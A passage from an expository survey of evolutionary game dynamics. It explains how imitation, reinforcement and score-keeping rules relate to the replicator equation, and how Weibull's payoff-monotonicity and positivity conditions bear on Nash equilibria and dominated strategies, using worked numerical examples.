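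In 1995, John Gale, Binmore and Larry Samuelson proposed a closely related model that gives a reason for the linear rate. Each person has an aspiration level and copies a random member of the population if their latest payoff falls short of it. Suppose aspirations are spread evenly between 0 and 5. A payoff of 4 then disappoints one person in five, and a payoff of 0 disappoints everyone. A user of A meets another user of A 70% of the time, so the chance of disappointment is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, the same as before. Because the response is linear, people can react to a single lucky or unlucky result and the population will still behave as if they knew their expected payoffs.

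If aspirations are not uniformly distributed, or the review rate falls nonlinearly with payoff, better strategies may still grow faster, but the result is no longer the replicator equation. In another of the textbook's models, people compare their own payoff with a randomly chosen person's, observing both with some error, and switch to that person's strategy if it appears to be doing better. This also generally gives a different equation, but near an equilibrium in which every strategy is in use, payoff differences are small and the equation is approximately a multiple of the replicator equation.

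### Schlag's improving rules

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked which rule a person with very little information should want to use. In each round, a person chooses an action, receives an uncertain payoff between known limits α and ω, and sees the action and payoff of one other person. They forget everything from earlier rounds and must use the same rule in every situation with these actions, since they cannot tell the situations apart. Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers the expected payoff from one round to the next, for any payoff distributions and any current choices by the others.

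An improving rule must be purely imitative, meaning that a person either repeats the action they just used or copies the one they just saw. If they sometimes switched to any other action, the switch would lower their expected payoff in a situation where that action always gives the minimum payoff and the other two give more.

Consider two people who use different actions and are equally likely to observe each other. On average, the user of the worse action must be at least as likely to switch as the user of the better one. But they see individual payoffs, which depend on luck, while this requirement concerns expected payoffs. Schlag's main theorem shows that only a linear response meets the requirement in every case. If the first person earned x and the second earned y, the probability that the first copies the second, minus the probability that the second would copy the first, must equal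 σ(y − x). The constant σ, which may differ between pairs of actions, lies between 0 and 1/(ω − α).

Copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 3, and a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, which is 4 on average. A safe player who observes a risky player sees a higher payoff 40% of the time and switches. A risky player who observes a safe player switches 60% of the time. The safe action therefore gains players, and in a very large population with random meetings everyone eventually uses it, although it pays less on average.

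Under Schlag's preferred rule, a player never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with probability (y − x)/(ω − α). In the example, a safe player who sees a payoff of 10 switches with probability 0.7, and a risky player who earned nothing switches with probability 0.3. The overall probabilities of switching are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 towards the risky action and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 towards the safe one. The difference, 0.1, is the difference in expected payoffs divided by 10.

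The expected improvement under any improving rule is proportional to σ times the squared difference in expected payoffs, so the best rules use the largest possible σ. Several rules do this. One copies the other person with probability (ω − x)/(ω − α), regardless of what that person earned. This is the aspiration model again, with aspirations spread evenly over the range of possible payoffs. Schlag chose proportional imitation among these rules because it is the only one that never copies a worse result. It also involves the least switching and makes the population's average payoff in the next round least variable.

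When everyone in a large population imitates proportionally and meets others at random, strategy i gains xᵢxⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ)/(ω − α) from every other strategy j in a round. Summing over all j gives xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)/(ω − α), which is a replicator equation in discrete time. In the coordination game, where payoffs range from 0 to 4, if the share playing A is 0.7, it grows to about 0.726 in one round.

This is a better reason for using the replicator equation than convenience, but the guarantee is narrow. In a game, expected payoffs are certain not to fall only if opponents repeat what they did in the last round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone can follow the best rule and end up worse off. The result also depends on each person observing exactly one other. *Which one should I imitate?* shows that when people observe two others, the best rule is a variant of proportional imitation, and the population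 follows a dynamic from a wider class that includes the replicator equation.

### Reinforcement without a population

A player with nobody to copy can still repeat what has worked. The psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated this principle in 1898 as the law of effect, and Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller turned it into a mathematical model in 1951. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) studied John Cross's version of that model, with all payoffs strictly between 0 and 1.

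The player chooses at random according to their current mixed strategy. If they choose action k and receive payoff V, the probability xₖ of k rises by δV(1 − xₖ), and the probability xₕ of every other action h falls by δVxₕ. The small number δ sets the step size. Even a low payoff makes the chosen action more likely, but by less than a high payoff would.

Adding 0.5 to every payoff and dividing by 5 fits the coordination game into this range, changing 4, 0, 2 and 3 to 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose both players choose A with probability 0.7, and let δ = 0.1. These are the first player's possible changes in one round.

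| First player | Second player | Payoff | New probability of A | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 | 0.727 | 0.49 |
| A | B | 0.1 | 0.703 | 0.21 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.21 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.651 | 0.09 |

The average new probability is 0.7021. The expected change, 0.0021, is δ times the replicator speed for the rescaled payoffs, which is 0.105/5 = 0.021. The same relation holds in general. When action i is chosen, with probability xᵢ, its probability rises by δpᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. When another action h is chosen, with probability xₕ, the probability of i falls by δpₕxᵢ on average. Weighting these changes by their probabilities and adding them gives δxᵢ(pᵢ − p̄), which is δ times the replicator speed.

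Single rounds can differ widely from this average. Börgers and Sarin therefore make the steps smaller and the rounds more frequent, holding the elapsed time t = δn fixed, where n is the number of rounds. The random differences average out, and in the limit the two players' mixed strategies at time t are, with probability one, those given by the two-population replicator equation from the same starting point.

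The approximation holds over any fixed stretch of time, but not forever. Suppose that every action pays 1/2 whatever anyone does. The replicator equation then leaves the probabilities unchanged. But a reinforced player who starts with two equally likely actions and happens to choose the first becomes a little more likely to choose it again, and eventually settles on one of the two. With δ = 0.01, the expected value of x(1 − x), which is zero only when the player has settled on one action, halves about every 28,000 rounds, or 280 units of time. If δ is ten times smaller, the halving takes ten times as many units of time, but the player still eventually settles on one action.

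Börgers and Sarin proved that, under the reinforcement process, players in every finite two-player game converge to pure strategies with probability one. In matching pennies, play under the replicator equation moves around the mixed equilibrium in closed loops. Under the reinforcement process, each player ends up showing the same side in every round, so one of them always loses. That player keeps reinforcing the losing choice because even a loss counts as a small positive payoff. Imitation in a finite population can also eliminate a strategy that would stay in use under the replicator equation, because once its last user gives it up, nobody is left to copy.

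### Accumulated payoffs

The replicator equation can also describe a player who keeps a score for each strategy. Toonsi and Shamma recall a derivation in which the score sᵢ adds up everything that strategy i would have earned so far, so that ṡᵢ = pᵢ. The player then sets

xᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

This formula, called the softmax, gives every strategy a positive probability, with higher probabilities for higher scores. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the ratio grows at the rate pᵢ − pⱼ, as under the replicator equation. In the coordination game, A has a probability of 0.7 when its score leads by about 0.85. The payoff difference at that point is 0.5, so the lead grows at the rate 0.5 and the probability rises at the rate 0.105.

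Fictitious play puts all the weight on the strategy with the highest score, whereas the softmax shifts weight towards that strategy gradually as its lead grows. In *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) studied a general family of such rules, in which the player maximises accumulated payoff minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. A player using scores needs the whole payoff vector, as a gradient player does but Cross's player does not.

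In discrete time, the score-keeping rule is known as exponential weights. It agrees with proportional imitation and biological reproduction when steps are small, but large steps can carry players past an equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker had already found a game in which this overshooting makes an evolutionarily stable state unstable. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared the three processes in a class of congestion games, where an option becomes less attractive as more people use it. The replicator equation and their biological model always converge in these games. Proportional imitation with large steps can converge, become unstable or behave chaotically, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Under exponential weights, increasing the step size leads to chaos in almost every case.

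## Payoff monotonicity and payoff positivity, 1990 to 1995

Imitation and reinforcement lead to the replicator equation only if people respond to payoffs in particular ways. Economists seldom know these details, so a result that holds only for the replicator equation is of limited use to them. Around 1990 they began to prove results for classes of rules under which strategies that earn more spread faster, a property that the plausible rules seemed to share.

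Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, explained that economists needed a general condition more than biologists did, because genetic inheritance leads to one standard equation, whereas people learn and imitate in many ways that depend on the situation. He therefore required only that fitter strategies increase relative to less fit ones. Nachbar (1990), in *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games*, had already studied a class of rules that includes the replicator equation. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Games*, studied games between players in different positions. Weibull's 1995 textbook stated these conditions in a common form.

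### Regular growth rates

Weibull describes a rule by its growth rates. If gᵢ(x) is the growth rate of strategy i when the population is in state x, the share of that strategy changes at the speed

ẋᵢ = xᵢ gᵢ(x).

Under the replicator equation, gᵢ(x) is the payoff of strategy i minus the population average. For other rules it can be a different function of the state, but Weibull requires it to be *regular*, which means two things. The growth rates, weighted by the shares, must sum to zero,

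x₁g₁(x) + … + xₙgₙ(x) = 0,

so that the shares always add up to one. The growth rates must also be Lipschitz continuous: the difference between the growth rates at two states can be at most some fixed multiple of the distance between the states. This excludes jumps and infinitely steep changes.

Lipschitz continuity guarantees that exactly one path leads from each starting state. If a small share x instead grew at the speed √x, its growth rate would be 1/√x. A share of zero could then stay at zero forever or start growing at any moment, reaching t²/4 after growing for a time t, and the equation would not determine which. Under a regular rule, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, and a strategy in use never disappears in finite time.

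Weibull thinks of such a rule as selection without mutation, because it acts only on behaviours that already exist. New behaviours come from outside, and one studies their effect by checking whether a state is stable under small disturbances. This is why gᵢ(x) is defined even when nobody uses strategy i. It is the rate at which the strategy would begin to spread if a few people tried it.

The growth rates may depend only on the present state, so the framework cannot represent a player who remembers or forecasts. The payoffs do not appear in gᵢ(x) because, in a given game, the state determines them. Regularity alone does not connect growth with payoffs, so a regular rule could make the worst strategy spread fastest.

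### Three ways to connect growth with payoffs

A regular rule is *payoff monotonic* if, at every state x and for every pair of strategies i and j, gᵢ(x) > gⱼ(x) exactly when strategy i earns more than strategy j. Strategies with equal payoffs therefore have equal growth rates. Nachbar called this property relative monotonicity, Samuelson and Zhang called it monotonicity, and Friedman called it order compatibility of "predynamics", his word for growth rates.

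A regular rule is *payoff positive* if gᵢ(x) always has the same sign as strategy i's payoff minus the average payoff. Strategies that earn more than the average gain share, those that earn less lose share, and those that earn exactly the average keep their share. Nachbar called this property sign preservation.

The third condition is much weaker. A regular rule is *weakly payoff positive* if, whenever some strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate.

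Suppose three strategies have shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and earn 3, 2 and 0, so the average payoff is 1. Each set of growth rates in this table has a weighted sum of zero.

| Growth rates | Monotonic here | Positive here | Weakly positive here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 (replicator equation) | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, −0.1, −0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.1, 0.5, −0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, −0.5, −1/6 | no | no | yes |
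| −1, −1, 2/3 | no | no | no |

A rule has to satisfy a condition at every state to pass, so one state can convict a rule but not acquit it.

One can easily think of behaviour that would produce most of these numbers. The growth rates 1, −0.1 and −0.3 arise if users of the three strategies reconsider at the rates 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5, respectively, and copy the first person they meet when they reconsider. Each strategy's growth rate is then the average reconsideration rate, 1.2, minus the rate for its own users. These people are content with a payoff of 3 and almost as unhappy with 2 as with 0, so the strategy with a payoff of 2 loses users even though its payoff is twice the average.

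With growth rates of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, people leave the worst strategy, and five out of six of them move to the one that pays 2, perhaps because it is easier to learn than the one that pays 3. With growth rates of 1, −0.5 and −1/6, equal numbers of people leave the other two strategies for the best one. The strategy that pays 2 has fewer users than the worst one, so losing the same number of people gives it a lower growth rate. Only the last set of growth rates seems perverse, because people leave both of the better strategies for the worst one.

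Neither of the two stronger conditions is clearly the right one. Positivity uses the population's average payoff as its benchmark, which people may have no way of knowing and no reason to care about. Monotonicity requires growth rates to follow the order of payoffs for every pair of strategies, including pairs of poor strategies that hardly anyone compares.

### How the conditions are related

With two strategies, monotonicity and positivity are the same condition. If both strategies are in use, the average payoff lies between their payoffs, so a strategy earns more than the average exactly when it earns more than the other. Since the weighted growth rates sum to zero, the strategy with the higher growth rate grows and the other shrinks, unless both rates are zero.

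All monotonic rules therefore move a population with two strategies in the same direction as the replicator equation, though not necessarily at the same speed. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, the mixed equilibrium is unstable under all of them. With three or more strategies, the conditions are no longer equivalent, as the table shows.

Payoff monotonicity and payoff positivity both imply weak positivity. For payoff positivity this is immediate, because every strategy that earns more than the average grows. For monotonicity there are two cases. If all the strategies in use earn the same, they have the same growth rate, which must be zero because the weighted sum of growth rates is zero. Any strategy that earns more than the average is then unused, and by monotonicity its growth rate is positive. If the strategies in use earn different amounts, the best of them earns more than the average and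 has the highest growth rate among them. That rate must be positive, because the rates are not all equal and their weighted sum is zero.

### Why stable states are equilibria

Weibull showed that weak positivity is enough for three conclusions about Nash equilibrium, even though it allows all but one of the good strategies to shrink and some bad ones to grow. Nachbar had suggested the main conclusions for monotonic rules, and Friedman had proved, under his own conditions, that asymptotically stable states are equilibria. In a survey three years after the textbook, Weibull defined only the two positivity conditions and left out monotonicity.

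The proofs use the fact that a population state is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no pure strategy earns more than the population average. If no strategy earns more than the average, every strategy in use must earn exactly the average, because if one earned less, another would have to earn more. Nobody can then gain by switching.

The easiest conclusion is that a stationary state in which every strategy is in use is an equilibrium. All growth rates are zero in such a state, so no strategy can earn more than the average, because weak positivity would require at least one such strategy to be growing.

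The second conclusion is that every Lyapunov stable state is an equilibrium. A stable state must be stationary, or a population that started there would leave. Suppose that it is not an equilibrium. Then:

1. Some strategy earns more than the average, and by weak positivity at least one such strategy, j, has a positive growth rate.
2. Strategies in use at a stationary state have a growth rate of zero, so nobody is using j.
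3. Growth rates are continuous, so the growth rate of j stays above some positive number δ throughout a small zone around the state.
4. If a share ε of the population tries j, this share is at least ε·exp(δt) after a time t, as long as the population remains in the zone.
5. A share cannot grow exponentially forever, so the population must leave the zone, however small ε was. The state is not Lyapunov stable.

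In the version of the hunt where half a stag is worth only 1, a population of stag hunters is at rest but not stable. If a share h switches to hare, the growth rate of hare under the replicator equation is 1 − h², which stays above 0.9 until h reaches 0.3. A share of one in a thousand therefore grows to three in ten within 6.3 units of time. Starting from one in a million only delays this until about time 14.

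The third conclusion is that if every strategy is in use at the start and the population converges to some state, that state is an equilibrium. The limit must be stationary, because the rule would move the population away from any other state. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some strategy absent there would have a positive growth rate at every state near the limit. The population would eventually stay near the limit, so that strategy's share would keep growing. This is impossible, because the share must also shrink to zero.

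The condition on the starting state is necessary, because a population made up entirely of stag hunters "converges" by never moving.

These results repair part of Nash's mass-action argument. If every strategy is present at the start and the frequencies become stable, they are at an equilibrium under every weakly payoff-positive rule. But the conditions do not guarantee that this will happen. The converse also fails because an equilibrium can be unstable, like the mixed one in the Stag Hunt.

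### Agreement and disagreement among monotonic rules

All payoff-monotonic rules have the same stationary states: those in which all strategies in use earn the same payoff. Under monotonicity, these strategies have equal growth rates exactly when their payoffs are equal, and growth rates that are equal must be zero. Rock-Paper-Scissors has four such states: the equal mixture, which is the equilibrium, and the three states in which everyone makes the same choice. Payoff-positive rules have the same stationary states.

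Whether these states are stable can still depend on the rule. Friedman found that Taylor and Jonker's theorem, that evolutionarily stable states attract nearby populations, does not extend to every rule that ranks strategies' rates of change by their payoffs. In his example, which resembles Rock-Paper-Scissors, each strategy wins about 30 against one of the others and loses nearly as much to the remaining one, and two users of the same strategy each lose between 2 and 5.

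The small loss makes common strategies slightly less attractive, so the equal mixture is evolutionarily stable. But the order of the payoffs still allows a wide range of directions at each state. Friedman chose directions near the outer limit everywhere, and the population spiralled away from the equal mixture. He ranked the strategies' speeds rather than their growth rates, but near the equal mixture all shares are about 1/3, so the two are almost proportional and the construction carries over to growth rates.

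Positivity allows a more robust prediction about sets of strategies than about single states. Weibull calls a set of pure strategies *closed under weakly better replies* if, whenever the population uses only strategies in the set, every strategy outside it earns less than the average. Under any payoff-positive rule, the set of states that use only these strategies is asymptotically stable. If a few people adopt outside strategies, those strategies still earn less than the average because payoffs change continuously. Their shares therefore shrink, and the population returns to these states.

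For example, add a fourth option to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. The new option earns −2 against the other three and 1 against itself, and the others earn nothing against it. If a share z of the population uses the new option, it earns 3z − 2. The original options earn zero on average, because what one of them wins another loses. The new option's payoff minus the population average is therefore

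(3z − 2)(1 − z).

Under every payoff-positive rule, the new option dies out if fewer than two thirds of the population use it at the start, and takes over if more than two thirds do. One can work this out from the payoffs alone, without solving any differential equation. Once the new option has died out, the population can cycle among rock, paper and scissors forever under the replicator equation. Weibull, who gives a similar example, calls a set like rock, paper and scissors a long-run survivor set if it contains no smaller set that is also asymptotically stable. One can therefore predict that these three strategies survive and the new option does not, but not how often people will use each of the three.

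### Several populations

When the two sides of a game, such as buyers and sellers, form separate populations, Weibull applies the conditions to each population. The weighted growth rates must sum to zero within each population, monotonicity compares only strategies available to the same population, and positivity uses that population's own average. The growth rates may depend on the state of all the populations. The three conclusions about equilibrium and their proofs still hold, and the conclusions now also cover equilibria in which the players use different strategies.

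An equilibrium is stable under all these rules if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, as when both hunters in the Stag Hunt hunt stag. When nearly everyone plays such an equilibrium, the equilibrium strategy is the only one in each population that earns more than the average. Under weak positivity its share must then grow, so the populations return to the equilibrium. Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt have this property, so which one hunters reach depends on where they start, and choosing among these rules cannot settle it.

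A pure equilibrium in which some player has another equally good reply is never asymptotically stable under a monotonic or payoff-positive rule. If some members of that player's population switch to the other reply, all members still earn the same payoff, so the rule does not move the population back.

Weak positivity is looser here because it places no restriction on a population in which everyone earns the same, so such a population may drift. In Weibull's example, one player wants to match the choice of the other, who is indifferent between the options. Any mixture by the indifferent player is part of some equilibrium. But if the indifferent player's population drifts towards its first option, almost none of these equilibria are stationary, and the only stable state is where both populations choose the first option.

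Mixed equilibria depend on details that the conditions do not specify. Friedman's example was a used-car market in which buyers either inspect a car or don't, and sellers either are honest or cheat. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Honest seller | Cheating seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer inspects** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Buyer does not inspect** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

Let x be the share of buyers who inspect and y the share of sellers who are honest. Inspecting earns 1 − 2y more than not inspecting, and honesty earns 2x − 1 more than cheating. In the only equilibrium, half of the buyers inspect and half of the sellers are honest. The replicator equation gives

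ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),  ẏ = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path, so the populations circle the equilibrium in closed loops. When many buyers inspect, honesty spreads. Inspection then wastes effort and declines, which makes cheating attractive again.

Now suppose that the sellers' speed varies. At each moment they move at

1 + k(2x − 1)(1 − 2y)

times the speed in the equation, where k is a number between −1 and 1. This factor is always positive, so it does not affect the sign or the order of any growth rate, and the rule still satisfies all three conditions. The product (2x − 1)(1 − 2y) is positive when most sellers are using the worse of their two strategies. If k is positive, sellers react faster at such times. With k = 0.5, for instance, they move 8% faster than usual when 70% of buyers inspect and 70% of sellers cheat.

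This small change determines whether the market settles down. The growth rate of H becomes k(2x − 1)²(1 − 2y)². H is largest at the equilibrium, so the populations spiral into it if k is positive. If k is negative, sellers react more slowly when most of them are making the wrong choice, and the populations spiral outwards towards the edges, where almost everyone in one population or the other does the same thing.

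Friedman noted that the equilibrium of this market could be stable or unstable depending on the rule, and Weibull made the same point with matching pennies. The tests rank strategies within a population but don't restrict how fast one population adjusts compared with another. Knowing only that better strategies spread faster is not enough to tell whether buyers and sellers will reach the equilibrium. But if they start with all four strategies in use and settle anywhere, they will settle at the equilibrium.

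Predictions about sets are less sensitive to such details. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, examined which sets of pure strategies, one for each population, are asymptotically stable under a stricter kind of monotonicity. Weibull's textbook gives the result for all payoff-positive rules: with several populations, a combination of such sets is asymptotically stable if and only if it is closed under weakly better replies. Payoff-positive rules therefore all agree on which combinations are stable. Each closed combination also contains a connected group of Nash equilibria such that, after any small change in the payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium near the group.

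In the used-car market, however, the only closed combination contains all the strategies of both populations. The prediction is then correct but empty.

### Gradient play

Gradient play and fictitious play are older than these conditions, and neither satisfies the main ones. Suppose a gradient player uses three strategies with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and they earn 3, 2 and 0. The unweighted average payoff is about 1.67, so the probabilities change at speeds of about 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Dividing these speeds by the probabilities gives growth rates of about 1.67, 3.33 and −16.7, so the second strategy grows at a higher rate than the first even though it earns less.

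| Strategy | Probability | Payoff | Speed | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.7 |

Strategy 2 earns less than strategy 1 but has twice its growth rate, so gradient play is not payoff monotonic. The player's average payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.6. Strategy 2 earns only 2 but still grows, because its payoff is above the unweighted average of the strategies' payoffs, so gradient play is not payoff positive either.

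Under gradient play, the best strategy always grows while every strategy is in use and the payoffs differ, because the highest payoff exceeds the unweighted average. Gradient play therefore satisfies weak positivity in the interior. It is not regular, however, because a strategy with probability zero can start growing at a positive speed if its payoff is high enough, and a strategy's growth rate can become arbitrarily large as its probability approaches zero.

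This evidence is not enough to call gradient play unnatural. Growth rates are the obvious measure when a strategy spreads through its users, since twice as many users can win twice as many converts. A growth rate is the speed divided by the current probability, and that reason for dividing doesn't apply to one person adjusting probabilities. Friedman defined order compatibility for speeds as well as for growth rates, and the speeds in the table are in the same order as the payoffs. He studied a version of gradient play in which unused strategies stay unused, and called it the "linear dynamic".

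Friedman's weakest condition does not rank strategies at all. Whenever the strategies in use earn different amounts, it requires that

p₁ẋ₁ + … + pₙẋₙ > 0,

where the pᵢ are the payoffs. A player who meets this condition would see their average payoff rise if the others stood still. In the example the sum is 3 × 1.33 + 2 × 0.33, or about 4.7. Friedman proved that under this condition every equilibrium is stationary and every asymptotically stable state is an equilibrium. If unused strategies can reappear, as in the usual form of gradient play, the stationary states are exactly the equilibria.

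This condition differs from weak payoff positivity, although both lead to equilibrium in much the same way. In the state with shares 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and payoffs 3, 2 and 0, growth rates of 0.25, −1 and 0.25 satisfy weak positivity because the best strategy grows. But they violate this condition. The speeds are 0.05, −0.2 and 0.15, and the sum above, of each speed times its payoff, is −0.25 because most of the people who leave the strategy that pays 2 move to the one that pays nothing.

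### Fictitious play and Nash's formula

In continuous-time fictitious play, the state is the record of past choices, and it moves straight towards a best reply. When strategies that pay 3, 2 and 0 have shares 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the best reply gains share at speed 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and each of the others loses share in proportion to its size. Dividing each speed by the strategy's share gives growth rates of 4, −1 and −1. The strategy that pays 2 shrinks although the average payoff is only 1, so the rule fails payoff positivity. It also fails payoff monotonicity, because the strategies that pay 2 and 0 shrink at the same rate.

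In fictitious play, only best replies can increase their share of the record, and at least one does unless the record already consists entirely of best replies. Fictitious play is therefore weakly positive too. Like gradient play, it is not regular, because an option a player has never chosen enters the record as soon as it becomes the best reply. The direction of movement also jumps whenever the best reply changes. Weibull's theorem therefore doesn't apply to fictitious play, though Brown had already proved the corresponding result about limits for zero-sum games.

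The formula in Nash's existence proof gives a similar verdict. Its continuous-time version, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, is

ẋᵢ = eᵢ − xᵢ(e₁ + … + eₙ),

where eᵢ is the amount by which strategy i beats the average payoff, or zero if it does not. Suppose that the shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the payoffs again 3, 2 and 0. The average is 1.9, so strategy 1 has an excess of 1.1 and strategy 2 an excess of 0.1. The share of strategy 2 changes at the speed 0.1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.86. It earns more than the average and shrinks, because the much better strategy 1 draws users away from it. Two strategies that both earn less than the average shrink at the same rate, whichever of them is worse, so the rule is not monotonic.

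Some later authors nevertheless call this rule payoff monotonic, because they define the term differently. Park, Shamma and Martins (2018), in *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, require that a rule be at rest exactly when the population is playing a best reply to the current payoffs, and that the sum in Friedman's condition never be negative. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic meets both requirements. The replicator equation satisfies all of Weibull's conditions but does not meet the first requirement here, since it can be at rest when nobody uses the best reply.

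## Dominated strategies as a test of the criteria, 1980 to 2022

Under a weakly payoff-positive rule, a population that starts with every strategy in use can settle only at an equilibrium, and no equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy. That argument does not apply when play never settles, but economists needed an answer for this case too. Milton Friedman argued in 1953, as Weibull recalls in his textbook, that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit, so the surviving firms behave as if their managers were perfectly rational. If selection works like this, it should at least remove strategies that earn less than some alternative whatever other players do.

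A dominated strategy can earn more than the average, so it is not obvious that learning must eliminate it. Suppose players choose between a safe option that always earns 1 and two bets, one that earns 3 if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, and one that earns 3 if the opponent goes right and nothing otherwise. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets earns 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does, so the safe option is dominated. If opponents go left 90% of the time, the bets earn 2.7 and 0.3 on average. If 80% of the players use the losing bet and 10% use each of the other options, the average payoff is 0.61. The safe option earns more than this, so it spreads despite being dominated.

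### Akin's theorem

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that such growth cannot last under the replicator equation. The proof follows the logarithms of the shares, because the logarithm of a share changes at that share's growth rate. Let x₁ be the share of the safe option and x₂ and x₃ the shares of the bets, and define

L = ½ ln x₂ + ½ ln x₃ − ln x₁.

Under the replicator equation, each strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the average payoff. The averages cancel in L, which therefore changes at the rate ½(p₂ + p₃) − p₁ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, whatever the opponents do, and grows without limit. Its first two terms are never positive because shares are at most one, so −ln x₁ also grows without limit and x₁ goes to zero. If all three shares start at 1/3, the safe option's share is at most ½e^(−t/2), which is below 0.4% after ten units of time.

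The same argument works for any mixture that dominates a strategy, provided that every strategy in the mixture is in use at the start. The payoff gap may then vary with the state, but it never falls below some positive number, because it is positive and continuous on a closed and bounded set of states.

Once a dominated strategy has almost disappeared, another strategy may be dominated in the game that remains. Samuelson and Zhang showed that the replicator equation removes these strategies too, round after round. In two-player games, a strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent. In the long run, players therefore act as if they replied optimally to some belief, expected their opponents to do the same, and so on, even if the population's mix of strategies never settles.

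The result depends on what counts as a strategy. In a thought experiment by Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull, some players always use an aggressive strategy that is strictly dominated. Others recognise whom they are facing and choose a best reply. When two of these sophisticated players meet, they earn 3 each. A sophisticated player who meets an aggressor does best to give way, and earns 2 while the aggressor earns 4. Two aggressors earn nothing. If a share h of the population is sophisticated, sophisticated players earn 2 + h on average and aggressors earn 4h, which are equal at h = 2/3. From some starting points, the replicator equation leads to this mix, in which a third of the population uses the dominated strategy. Akin's theorem still holds, because "always be aggressive" is not dominated in the larger game that includes the option of recognising opponents.

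### Rewarding success without removing mixtures' victims

Nachbar showed that payoff monotonicity is enough to eliminate a strategy dominated by another pure strategy. The dominating strategy always has the higher growth rate, and continuity keeps the difference above some positive number, so the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share goes to zero. This argument fails if only a mixture dominates the strategy, because monotonicity applies only to the growth rates of pure strategies, and the mixture has no growth rate of its own.

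Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer designed a game in 1992 that exposes the difference. It adds a fourth option to a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| **Paper** | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Fourth** | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns about 1.117 against any of those three and 0.1 against the fourth option. The fourth option earns 1.1 against any of the three and 0 against itself, so the mixture strictly dominates it. No pure strategy dominates it, because rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 against one of the three.

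Björnerstedt used this game to show that a dominated strategy can survive under a payoff-monotonic rule. In his example, almost only the people with the lowest payoff reconsider their strategy, and they copy the first person they meet. Weibull compares this to a bank that closes the worst firms in a market while new firms imitate existing ones. For example, people who earn d more than the worst strategy might reconsider at the rate e^(−3d). People with better strategies then reconsider less often, so the rule is monotonic.

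Now suppose that half the population plays rock and half plays the fourth option, with a handful of people using paper and scissors.

| | Payoff | Rate of reconsidering | Growth rate | Growth rate under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.55 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1.225 | 0.029 | 0.194 | 0.675 |
| **Scissors** | 0.05 | 1 | −0.777 | −0.5 |
| **Fourth** | 0.55 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
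| **Average of the first three** | 0.608 | | −0.194 | 0.058 |

Paper displaces rock until about half the population plays paper and half plays the fourth option. Scissors then displaces paper, and rock displaces scissors. The long-run outcome depends on the rates in the table. Under Björnerstedt's rule, scissors declines four times as fast as paper grows. With each cycle, the population comes closer to the three half-and-half states and spends longer near them, and the fourth option keeps returning to a share of about one half. Under the replicator equation, paper grows faster than scissors declines, which pushes the population away from this cycle, and the fourth option dies out.

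The fourth option is never the best choice, but it is seldom the worst. It survives because these people respond strongly to failure and hardly at all to outstanding success. But if the population starts close to an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, the fourth option earns the least and disappears.

### Comparing mixtures

In the last row of the table, the mixture earns more than the fourth option (0.608 against 0.55), but the average growth rate of its components is lower (−0.194 against 0). Samuelson and Zhang excluded such cases with a condition called *aggregate monotonicity*. For any two mixed strategies y and z, if y earns more than z, then the average growth rate weighted by y must be higher than the average weighted by z.

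This condition leaves almost nothing but the replicator equation. Suppose three strategies earn 3, 2 and 0. A mixture that uses the first with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3 earns 2, the same as the second strategy. Mixtures with slightly more weight on the first strategy must have a higher growth rate than the second strategy, and those with slightly less must have a lower one, so by continuity this mixture has exactly the same growth rate. The second growth rate therefore lies two thirds of the way from the third to the first, just as its payoff does. In general, growth rates must lie on a straight line when plotted against payoffs, so

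gᵢ(x) = λ(x)(pᵢ − p̄),

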